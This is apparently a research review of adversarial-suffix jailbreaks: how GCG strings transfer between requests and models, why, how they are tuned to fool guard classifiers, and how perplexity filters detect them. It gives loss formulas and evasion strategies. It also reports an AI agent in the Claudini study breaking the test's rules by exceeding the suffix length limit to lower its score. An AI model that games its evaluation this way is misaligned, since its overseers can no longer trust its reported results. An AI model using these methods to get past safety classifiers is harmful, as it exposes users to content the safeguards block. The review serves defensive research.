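A string that works on one request often works on other requests to the same model if that model is easy to jailbreak. Strings transfer less reliably between models, and researchers have proposed several explanations for why some do.

### Transfer between requests on one model

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open chat models, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. Transfer was most common on Qwen2.5-3B and rarest on Llama-3.2-1B, with Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat in between. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes. Some suffixes worked on many requests, and a suffix could fail on the request it was made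 for but succeed on others. In a smaller test on Llama 3.2, ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded in 552 of 40,000 suffix-request pairs, or 1.4%.

The target text may help explain why some strings work on many requests. Part of a target opening names the topic of the request, while other parts, such as "Sure" or the label of a first step, would suit any request. Most of the tokens that Wang and Qi's loss emphasises are formatting tokens. The resulting suffixes made the model answer other requests in the same format, for example as numbered steps or a mathematical theorem. Four suffixes they printed, each tuned on one request, worked on 76% to 96% of new requests. Wang and Qi selected these examples, so a typical suffix probably does worse.

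Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that strings can also transfer to new subjects. They tuned strings on 25 AdvBench requests and tested them on 25 others and on four other sets, including hate speech and controversial topics. On four models trained to refuse only by imitating example replies, the strings worked better on the new AdvBench requests than on the ones they were tuned on. They were also effective on three of the other sets but noticeably less so on the fourth. All the requests were similar in length, so the strings might work less well on longer ones.

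### The 2023 results on commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues tested their multi-model strings on five commercial chatbots. They had tuned two of the strings on two versions of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco. They also joined three strings into one long suffix. The table gives success rates on 388 requests not used in the search. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some results, such as 87.9% instead of 86.6% for GPT-3.5.

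| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two strings tuned on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| String tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three strings joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
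| Any of the four strings above | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts a request as a success if at least one of the three short strings or the joined string worked. Adding strings can raise this count but never lower it. Suppose each of four strings works on 30% of requests. The combined rate is 30% if they all work on the same requests, but 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) if their successes are independent, even though each string still works on only 30%.

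The real strings often succeeded on the same requests. On GPT-4, the rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% would have combined to 65% if the successes had been independent, but all four strings together reached only 46.9%. On GPT-3.5, the joined string alone reached 79.6%, most of the combined 86.6%. The combined rate is a fair measure for an attacker who can retry freely, but it overstates how well any one string transfers. Even the 34.3% is slightly inflated, because it is the better of two results.

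Repeated sampling also inflated PaLM-2's success rate. The model's replies varied between attempts, so Zou and colleagues generated eight per prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. With four strings, the attack had up to 32 chances to succeed on each request.

Trained refusals may not be the only reason for Claude 2's very low rates. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface, unlike the developer API, seemed to apply a separate content filter before the model replied. The joined string did worse on GPT-4 than the short ones because GPT-4 more often failed to understand it and asked for clarification.

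A longer search could also reduce transfer. In the run on four open models, the loss fell steeply during the first half, and success on the commercial models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the transfer rate began to fall. A likely reason is overfitting. The search only measures the loss on the source models, so once it has found what works on all of them, it can lower the loss further by exploiting quirks that the target doesn't share. The strings in the table had the lowest loss after 500 steps, so stopping earlier might have produced higher transfer rates.

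### Tests on more models

Meade and colleagues repeated the experiment on 13 open models, with three strings for each of the three combinations of source models. They used Llama Guard to judge the replies and measured how much each string raised a model's success rate over its rate without the string. The strings transferred to some models, including MPT-7B-Chat, but on average they did not raise the success rate on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat or one version of Starling-7B.

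These three models had all gone through preference training, which uses comparisons between replies to make the better ones more likely. Models trained only to imitate example replies were usually easier to attack, although the strings also failed on one of them, OpenChat-3.5-7B. This pattern could explain part of the difference from the 2023 results, since Zou and colleagues mostly tested open models without preference training for safety.

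Meade and colleagues also tuned strings directly on the preference-trained models, and these did not transfer consistently either. Strings tuned on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. But the strings tuned on the larger model raised the success rate on that model by only four percentage points on average, so their failure on the smaller one reflects the difficulty of the search more than differences between the models.

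The researchers reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They couldn't tell whether OpenAI had patched its models against such strings. They claimed that GCG does not reliably find transferable strings, but not that no such strings exist. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) later published the study in a journal as *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, with the milder conclusion that the strings are "not consistently transferable".

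Later measurements of success rates are mostly low. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG strings succeeded on 9.0% of requests to Llama-2, 7.5% to Phi-2, 15.5% to GPT-3.5 and 17.0% to GPT-4. It takes the higher rates on the OpenAI models as a sign that different models share weaknesses. However, GPT-4 had answered 8.0% of the 2023 requests without any string, so some of the 17.0% may not be due to the attack.

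In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested prompt injection on models released in 2025. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides an instruction in a document or email so that an AI agent carries it out while working for someone else. The researchers put optimised tokens on both sides of the instruction and counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the action the attacker intended, such as sending an email. Strings tuned on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They transferred much better to other Qwen models.

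These figures are not directly comparable with jailbreak rates, because making an agent call the right tool with the right details is harder than getting a model to answer in text. Even on Qwen3-4B itself, GCG succeeded only 24.1% of the time, partly because the search was unstable with the computing time available. Still, the gap in success rates between models related to Qwen and the commercial models suggests that transfer depends heavily on similarity to the source model.

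### Shared training data and shared features

Zou and colleagues suggested that their strings worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. Researchers had found that attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs than between independent models. The higher success rate on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4 and Claude 2 fits this explanation, but those two models may simply be harder to jailbreak.

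The explanation does not account for all the results. Strings tuned on Vicuna also worked on PaLM-2, and adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. In another comparison, strings tuned on LLaMA models trained on Claude's replies had the highest average transfer rate. That average covered several commercial models, so it does not show whether training on Claude's replies made the strings work better against Claude in particular.

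Training a model on another model's replies does not give it the same resistance to attack. Meade and colleagues trained a basic version of Llama-2 on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across five test sets, the copy gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of requests, almost as few as the original. But GCG's success rate against the copy rose sharply within the first few steps, while the original resisted for much longer. A string that works on an imitation may therefore exploit a weakness that the original doesn't have.

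Research on image classifiers offers a more general explanation. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that these classifiers rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the right label but that small changes to the image can reverse. Because these patterns are present in the data, different models learn the same ones, and an attack that alters them can fool many models. Zou and colleagues considered this a possible reason for transfer between language models, including models that different developers had trained on similar text.

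Wallace and colleagues found a simple example in text, a negative pronoun that several models had learned to use as a shortcut from the same data. For chat models, the features could plausibly be associations between a helpful reply and certain tokens, such as the formatting tokens common in Wang and Qi's strings. However, neither experiment on chat models isolated such a feature and showed that it caused transfer.

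Some transferable strings may also work partly because they contain readable instructions. Zou and colleagues found a phrase in one string that roughly asked the model to agree and then restate the request, as the target opening does. In their experience, such phrases were more common in strings tuned on several requests and models. Any model that follows instructions could respond to them, whatever its tokens or weights. But the phrases can't explain the whole effect, because a plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" worked much less well on the commercial models than the strings did.

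### Similar internal representations

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested whether attacks transfer better between models that represent text similarly. It compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its vector for the last token, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the nearest vectors. If G is the set of all such pairs in one model and G′ the set in another, the similarity is

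similarity = (number of pairs in both G and G′) / (number of pairs in at least one of them)

A score of 1 means both models put the same prompts close together. If they agree on half of each prompt's 100 neighbours, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure works even if the models' vectors have different lengths, because it compares only which prompts are neighbours. Using harmless prompts also keeps the score from depending directly on how the models refuse.

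Angell and colleagues then applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and had every model generate ten replies to each prompt. They measured a jailbreak's strength on one model by its average StrongREJECT score, and its success on another by its highest score. In pairs of very similar models, strength on one always predicted success on the other well. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so similarity seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The relationship was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

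This comparison covered many kinds of jailbreak, and similar models often come from the same family and have similar safety training. Angell and colleagues addressed both limitations in a further experiment. They trained a "student" model on 52,000 replies that a "teacher" model from another family had given to harmless requests, and included the student's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. For one pair, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma teacher, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. This means the two models shared about 59 out of 100 neighbours, up from about 44.

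In all three pairs tested, GCG suffixes tuned on the trained student worked better on the teacher than suffixes tuned on the original student. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the student and saw transfer improve. But the training may also have changed the student in other ways, such as its style of reply, so similarity may not be the only cause. The experiment connects this explanation to the one about shared training data, since training a student on a teacher's replies also makes it represent text more like the teacher does. An attacker could therefore use harmless replies from a secret model to help build a better source model.

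### The refusal direction

Similarity between models does not explain why one string transfers better than another. To study this, Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction, which Andy Arditi and colleagues had described in 2024. In a given layer, it is the average of the last token's vectors over a set of harmful prompts, minus the same average over harmless ones:

v = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

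Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting this direction from a model's internal values makes it refuse harmful requests less often, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The dot product of a prompt's vector with v therefore indicates how strongly the prompt activates refusal. If a is the vector for a request alone and a′ the vector after adding a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

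push = a · v − a′ · v

In an invented example with two-number vectors, the harmful prompts average (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1), so the difference between them, v, is (2, 0). A suffix moves a request's vector from (3.0, 1.0) to (1.5, 1.5). Its dot product with v falls from 6 to 3, so the push is 3. The vector also moves by 0.5 at a right angle to v. Ball and colleagues measured this kind of movement separately, as the orthogonal shift.

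They fitted statistical models to 990,000 combinations of suffix and request for each chat model, leaving out the request used to make each suffix. The statistical models allowed for some requests being easier and some suffixes being stronger. The table converts their published coefficients into the factor by which the odds of success rise when a measure increases by one standard deviation. The last column uses the chat model's own vectors to measure how similar in meaning the new request is to the original.

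| Model | Push away from refusal | Orthogonal shift | Similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 18 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

On Qwen2.5, increasing the push by one standard deviation would raise a combination's chance of success from 10% to 59%, while increasing the similarity of the requests by one standard deviation would raise it only to 17%. Similarity of meaning accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in success on any model. When Ball and colleagues considered the other measures together, the push remained a strong predictor, but the orthogonal shift helped on two models and hurt on the other two. Requests that strongly activated refusal on their own were harder to attack on three of the four models.

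The push explains less than might be expected from these large numbers. The researchers measured it just before the reply, after the model had processed the new request and suffix. A model that is about to comply will probably show less refusal at that point, however the suffix caused this. The measurement can therefore show where the change happened, but not why that suffix caused it on that request. One possible reason, based on the attention results in the previous section, is that a suffix that dominates the template tokens leaves less room for any request to have an influence.

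Ball and colleagues also changed GCG's loss to reward a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised the share of successful combinations from 1.4% to 2.1%, while the two strongest settings lowered it. Rewarding the orthogonal shift raised the share from 1.5% to 2.7% (53 of 2,000). These results suggest that the push and the shift have some causal role, but the gains are small, and choosing the best of six settings makes them look larger. Rewording requests to activate refusal less also helped only slightly, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

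Suffixes from Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen2.5 than the reverse. Llama 3.2 was better defended, so a suffix that overcame its refusals may have had a stronger effect in general. But Qwen2.5 was also easier to attack, which alone could produce the same result. Separating these effects would require testing suffixes from both models on the same third model. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5, a larger push again predicted success. Too few attacks succeeded in the other direction to find any reliable pattern.

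### Surrogate classifiers from part of a model

If a model decides in its early layers whether to refuse, an attacker may need only part of the model. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by building small classifiers from the first layers of a chat model. They kept those layers unchanged and trained one simple added calculation to predict, from the last token's vector, whether the full model would refuse. They call the best of these classifiers a surrogate classifier because it stands in for the model's internal safety decision.

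On four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, surrogates that used only 20% of the layers predicted refusals of ordinary requests well, with F1 scores above 0.8. F1 combines missed refusals and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. Predicting the effect of attacks took more layers. Once a surrogate contained more than half of Llama-2-7B-Chat, over 95% of the GCG strings that had worked on the full model also worked on the surrogate.

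The researchers then used GCG to search for strings that would make the surrogates classify a harmful request as one the model would answer. GCG's ordinary target is to make an agreeing opening more likely. Strings tuned on half of Llama-2 got past the full model's refusals for 70% of requests, compared with 22% for strings tuned on the full model with the ordinary target. The search also took 350 seconds per request instead of 850 and used 14 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 31.

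The gain probably comes partly from the new loss, which rewards any change that moves the request away from refusal. Surrogates made from too many layers tended to work less well, perhaps because later layers mix the safety decision with information needed to write the reply. The 70% counts any reply that is not a refusal, so it does not measure how many replies were useful or harmful. The ordinary attack had already reached 91% on Granite and 94% on Qwen2.5 with the same requests, which left little room for improvement.

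These results suggest that attacking a chat model's refusals can resemble attacking a safety classifier. They are weaker evidence about transfer to a separately trained classifier, because a surrogate contains the target's own first layers and the two process the string identically through those layers. A separate classifier usually has different weights and may have a different vocabulary and definition of harm. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues left transfer between different models to future work.

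An attacker who has a guard model's weights could try the same shortcut of searching on only part of the model. Without the weights, the attacker would have to train a substitute on the classifier's verdicts or on some related model. Angell and colleagues' results with student models suggest that training a substitute can improve transfer, but those models imitated full replies, which contain much more information than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".

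Starting from the same weights doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer in either direction between open chat models and versions of the same models with a small set of extra trained weights. Those weights were a defence designed to disrupt the search for suffixes, so ordinary fine-tuning may change a model's weaknesses less. But the result shows that a developer can make a classifier's weaknesses differ from those of the public model it started from.

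## Turning the method against safety classifiers

To aim GCG at a separate safety classifier, an attacker replaces only the loss. The search then optimizes for the verdict "safe" on a harmful text instead of an agreeing reply. With access to the weights, researchers have got most of their harmful test prompts past several widely used open guard models. Fewer experiments have measured how often the main model then gives a harmful answer.

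### The objective against a classifier

A string tuned on one harmful text may depend on that text's wording, so Mangaokar and colleagues averaged over many. If r_1 to r_m are harmful texts, their search looks for the string s with the highest value of

[P(safe | s + r_1) + … + P(safe | s + r_m)] / m

where P is the classifier's probability for the harmless verdict, and the plus sign after s means placing the string before the text. All the texts have the same target, so the attacker doesn't have to write a suitable opening for each request.

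Averaging probabilities can rank strings differently from averaging GCG's usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability. Suppose one string gives two texts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while another gives both texts 0.5. Both strings have an average probability of 0.5, so a search based on that average would rank them equally. The average loss is 1.20 for the first string and 0.69 for the second, so a search based on the logarithm would choose the second, which brings both texts to the threshold for passing.

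The gradients differ too. Let z be the raw score for "safe" minus the raw score for "unsafe", and p the probability of "safe". A small increase in z raises p at a rate of p(1 − p) and lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p. For a text the classifier confidently flags, with p = 0.01, these rates are about 0.01 and 0.99. A search that averages probabilities therefore gets almost no guidance from the texts that are hardest to get past the classifier.

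### Changing a verdict and changing a reply

An attacker should find it easier to control a classifier's one-word verdict than a main model's long reply, because nothing has to follow the verdict. Zhu and colleagues found that attacks on a main model often fail after the model has agreed to the request.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) offers a rough way to quantify the difference. In its experiments, across models of very different sizes, an attacker had to control 16 to 25 bits of input for each bit of output. A two-valued verdict is one bit, and a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 is about 15 bits. At that ratio, an attacker could set a verdict with one or two input tokens, but would need 160 to 250 to set ten arbitrary output tokens.

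The ratio comes mainly from attacks that changed the model's internal values directly, although attacks that changed tokens gave a similar ratio. It is not a strict limit. In Zou and colleagues' tests, 20-token strings made Vicuna reproduce exact texts that averaged 16 tokens. Those texts were much more predictable than arbitrary tokens, and a string may work partly by including words from the target.

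Some features of guard models make the attack harder. A guard model's template adds instructions around the user's text, which can weaken the string's effect. Some guard models write out their reasoning before the verdict, so the target is longer than one token. An operator can also set the threshold for flagging text well below 0.5, so the string has to lower the unsafe score further.

*DARWIN* allows a loose comparison between guard models and chat models under TAP, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request in ordinary language and drops the less promising versions. TAP succeeded on 58.7% of requests against Qwen3Guard and 44.2% against YuFeng-XGuard, two open guard models. Against four chat models, its success rate ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Somewhat higher rates are to be expected for guard models, because the attack succeeds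 if a guard model passes the request, while a chat model has to answer it.

### Attacking a guard model that reads the reply

In early 2024, Mangaokar and colleagues attacked systems with an output classifier. For most tests, they used an ordinary chat model as the guard and asked it whether the reply was harmful. The guard read only the reply, so the main model had to reproduce the adversarial string there. Longer strings fooled the guard more often, but the main model was less likely to reproduce them exactly.

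The researchers tuned each 20-token string on 20 harmful replies written by an uncensored model. They then tested it with 100 AdvBench requests, adding it to GCG attacks built on smaller open models:

| Main model | Guard model | GCG, no guard | GCG, with guard | GCG plus a string tuned on the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | Llama-2-70B | 90% | 16% | 59% |
| Vicuna-33B | Vicuna-33B | 90% | 14% | 61% |
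| Guanaco-13B | Llama-2-70B | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Guanaco-13B | Vicuna-33B | 88% | 14% | 83% |
| Llama-2-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-2-70B | Vicuna-33B | 0% | 0% | 1% |

With Vicuna-33B as the main model and Llama-2-70B as the guard, the guard removed 74 of the 90 percentage points of attack success, and the string restored 43 of those 74. With Llama-2-70B as the main model, fooling the guard barely helped, because the GCG attacks had not overcome the main model's own refusals.

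The 95% success rate for Guanaco is higher than the rate without a guard. Mangaokar and colleagues attribute such cases to the extra text in the prompt, which can make the main model more willing to answer. They counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so the rates probably include some useless answers.

They tested one purpose-built classifier, the original Llama Guard, with main models that had little or no safety training. One of these, Mistral-7B, answered 99% of the requests without any attack. Llama Guard cut this to 48%, and a tuned string raised it back up to 91%.

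A random search that used only the guard's output probabilities did about as well as the gradient-based search. It reached 55% compared with 59% in the first row of the table, and 73% compared with 61% in the second. Withholding the weights therefore protects a guard model much less if the service still returns probabilities. Strings tuned on four small open chat models also worked against guards that the attacker could not query, including GPT-3.5 used as a guard.

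### When the main model still refuses

*SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes its own guard method, reports how many attack prompts passed each guard and how many of those also produced a harmful answer. The table shows its results for Llama Guard as an input classifier, with GCG suffixes for 100 requests. The search that produced the suffixes did not target Llama Guard.

| Main model | Harmful answers, no guard | Prompts that passed Llama Guard | Prompts that passed and got a harmful answer |
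|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 89% | 39% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 39% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 39% | 0% |

Llama Guard passed the same share of prompts in all three cases, so the difference in harmful answers came from the main models. Several guards have identical pass rates for the two Qwen models, which suggests that the researchers reused the same suffixes. Qwen3.5's 0% rate of harmful answers may therefore partly reflect suffixes that transferred poorly to it, but the model also gave no harmful answers to 1,000 handwritten jailbreaks.

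For the first two models, multiplying the first two columns gives 35% and 5%, close to the measured 37% and 5%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, use this kind of product as their measure of success for the whole attack:

combined success = ASR × (1 − share of attacks detected)

Multiplying the jailbreak rate by the evasion rate gives the true combined rate only if jailbreaking the main model and evading the detector are independent. That is plausible when the search optimized prompts against the main model alone, but less so when it optimized them against both. If half the prompts jailbreak the model and half evade the detector, the product is 25%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Counting the prompts that do both gives the combined rate without assuming independence.

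### Measured robustness of open guard models

Developers usually test guard models on fixed collections of prompts, which contain few or no strings tuned against the guard. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 such prompts, 935 of them harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. Its accuracy was 91.0% on attack prompts from public collections but 33.8% on 145 prompts created for the study. Granite Guardian 3.2, an IBM model, had the smallest gap between the two sets, at 6.5 percentage points.

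Young suggests that the guard models had already seen some of the public prompts in training. The new prompts were also of a different kind and may simply have been harder, since many presented a harmful request as business or research work. Two of the guard models, including Granite Guardian 3.2, sometimes wrote harmful content instead of giving a verdict.

To test guard models against an attacker who adapts to them, researchers can put both goals into one loss. Zhang and colleagues used

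L = (1 − λ) × L_main + λ × L_evasion

where L_main is GCG's usual loss for an agreeing opening, L_evasion falls as the detector becomes less likely to flag the prompt, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. They aimed it at detectors that read the main model's internal values. One of these, HiddenDetect, missed nearly all the attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, while the attacks jailbroke the two models 81% and 90% of the time.

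In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to separate guard models, with Llama-3-8B as the main model. They tested 50 harmful prompts with 20-token suffixes. LADE, in the last row, is their own defence.

| Defence | Attacks flagged, ordinary GCG | Attacks flagged, search also aimed at the defence |
|---|---|---|
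| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61.3% | 0% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

The search tested only 128 candidates at each of 200 steps, a tenth of the total in Zou and colleagues' original set-up. A high detection rate for ordinary GCG strings is therefore poor evidence of robustness, because the search that produced them was not designed to evade the guard.

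Lee and colleagues attribute the steep falls to the guard being separate from the main model. The search can optimize for an agreeing reply from the main model and a "safe" verdict from the guard with little conflict between the two goals. LADE relies on the main model itself, comparing its probabilities for the first token of the reply with those for known harmful requests. The attacker has to change these probabilities and still get a harmful reply from the same model, which is harder, though LADE still missed about half the attacks.

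The table shows only how often each defence flagged the prompts, so the 2% for Llama Guard 3 does not mean that Llama-3 gave harmful answers to the other 98%. Some percentages in the ordinary GCG column are impossible with 50 prompts. They would fit 300 prompts, 50 for each of the six main models in the study, in which case the two columns do not cover exactly the same attacks.

In one *SelfGrader* experiment, however, an adversarial suffix did not help jailbreaks get past Llama Guard and may have made them easier to catch. The researchers used random search to find a suffix that made Llama Guard's "safe" verdict more likely, then added it to handwritten jailbreaks. Llama Guard passed 47.1% of these prompts, compared with 56.1% of the handwritten jailbreaks in the study's other tests. The researchers suggest that the guard's long instructions weakened the suffix's effect.

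This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The explanation implies that the search did not fully account for those instructions. An attacker with the weights can include them in the search, just as GCG includes the chat template. The researchers also seem to have reused one suffix for all the prompts, whereas Lee and colleagues ran a separate search for each one.

### AI agents that redesign the search

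Researchers can underestimate an attack's strength if they run an existing method with its usual settings. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents instead rewrote the search algorithm. They attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI classifier that judges a text against a written policy. The classifier normally reasons before giving its verdict, so the loss used a target output longer than one word.

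The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with code and results for 33 published methods. It repeatedly proposed a new variant, wrote the code, ran it with a fixed amount of compute and used the result to plan the next one. Each variant's score was its loss on a single harmful request. The researchers then tested the methods on 40 other requests, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They ran the process twice, and the second agent could not see the first one's work.

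| Method | Loss on the training request | Loss on the 40 test requests | Success on the test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG (Li and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| Agent-designed, run 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent-designed, run 2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The I-GCG in this table is a 2024 method by Qizhang Li and colleagues that rescales gradients inside the model, and it did best of the 33 published methods. It is different from Jia and colleagues' method, which *Claudini* calls MC-GCG.

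The published methods overfitted to the training request. They reduced its loss almost to zero, but partly by exploiting features specific to it, so the loss was much higher on other requests. TAO had the lowest training loss in the table and the lowest success rate. The agents' methods fitted the training request less closely, but their loss rose much less on new ones. Zou and colleagues had seen a similar pattern between models, when success on commercial chatbots began to fall late in the search. Attackers who want a universal string, and anyone testing a classifier, should therefore judge a string on requests left out of the search.

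The rates of 47.5% and 80% correspond to 19 and 32 successes out of 40 requests, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. The exact rates are less certain, because with so few requests a measured 80% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 65% to 90%. The researchers also reported the variant from each run that succeeded most often on those same 40 requests, which favours the agents because each run produced many variants.

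The attack also needs the classifier's weights. The test had no main model behind the classifier, so the 80% measures only how often the classifier passed a harmful request.

The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of known methods and adjusting settings. In run 1, the best method combined MAC's averaged gradients with TAO's ranking of tokens by direction. In run 2, the best method combined Jia and colleagues' merging of several swaps with iterated local search, a standard technique that searches until it stops improving, changes a few tokens, searches again briefly, and keeps the new result if it is better. The agents' few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search improving again.

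The agents depended heavily on the published methods. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 when it had the full library and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. Late in run 1, the agent also began to lower its score by breaking the rules of the test, for example by exceeding the suffix length limit. This greatly reduced the training loss but did not help on the test requests.

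That separate test also provides a comparison of the 33 methods at equal compute. Each method had 15 tokens with which to make a model produce ten random tokens. The researchers removed parts designed specifically for jailbreaking, such as TAO's penalties for refusals, so the results measure only the quality of the search. They also tuned the settings of the stronger methods automatically, with 100 trials each on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the average loss on five models for some of the methods:

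| Method | Usual settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| I-GCG (Li and colleagues) | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| MC-GCG (Jia and colleagues) | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe sampling | 4.10 | |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | |
| PEZ | 11.21 | |
| Best agent-designed method | 1.85 | |

Plain GCG with tuned settings did as well as TAO with its usual settings and better than the other published methods shown with theirs. The reported gains of later methods over GCG may therefore come partly from comparing a tuned method with an untuned one. The agents' advantage also did not hold on Llama-2-7B, where their two best methods had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, while GCG reached 4.15 with its usual settings and 3.05 with tuned ones.

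## Filtering, rewriting and randomising the input

The strings that GCG and its successors find are usually improbable as text, and small changes often stop them from working. An operator can exploit both weaknesses without retraining any model by filtering, rewriting or randomly altering a request before it reaches the classifier or the main model. Researchers have mostly tested these defences on attacks against a main model's refusals, so the results are only indirect evidence about noise prefixes aimed at a classifier.

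### Perplexity

Perplexity combines the probabilities that a language model gives to a text's tokens into one number, which is high for improbable text. For a text of n tokens, x_1 to x_n,

perplexity = exp(−[log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + … + log p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})] / n)

If every token has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Suppose the four tokens of a request have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.001, or 5.6. An attacker adds four meaningless tokens to the front, each with a probability of 0.0001. If the probabilities of the request's tokens stay the same, the perplexity of all eight tokens is 237.

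*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts that GCG had produced from 67 harmful requests. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. The rest scored above 200, except for prompts whose suffix was still GCG's initial row of exclamation marks.

The simplest filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Because perplexity is an average, an attacker can lower it by adding ordinary text. In the table, every ordinary token has a probability of 0.1 and every token of a 20-token string has a probability of 0.0001:

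| Text scored | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 20 | 10 |
| String and request | 40 | 316 |
| String, request and a long harmless passage | 200 | 20 |
| Ten tokens from inside the string | 10 | 10,000 |

A filter with a threshold of 100 would flag the string and request but pass them once the attacker added the passage. Splitting the text into ten-token windows and scoring each separately solves this problem. At least one window always falls entirely inside a 20-token string, so the harmless passage doesn't affect that window's score. A five-token string can fill only half a window, and that window would score 316.

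### Detection and false positives

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Neel Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on GCG suffixes, computing perplexity with each of five open chat models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so neither filter flagged a harmful request that had no suffix. The whole-prompt filter missed at most 1% of the attacks on any model, and the windowed filter caught them all.

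The filters also flagged harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, on average 6.3% when they checked whole prompts and 8.9% when they checked windows of text. The windowed filter's false positive rate ranged from 2.5% with one scoring model to 16.2% with another. AdvBench requests are short and similar, so a threshold based on them is probably too strict for ordinary requests, which vary more. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject about one harmless request in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead.

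Alon and Kamfonas compared their attack prompts with about 175,000 harmless ones. Some harmless prompts had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks, but many of these were very short, while a GCG prompt contains a full request and a long suffix. They therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts in the test set, but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people.

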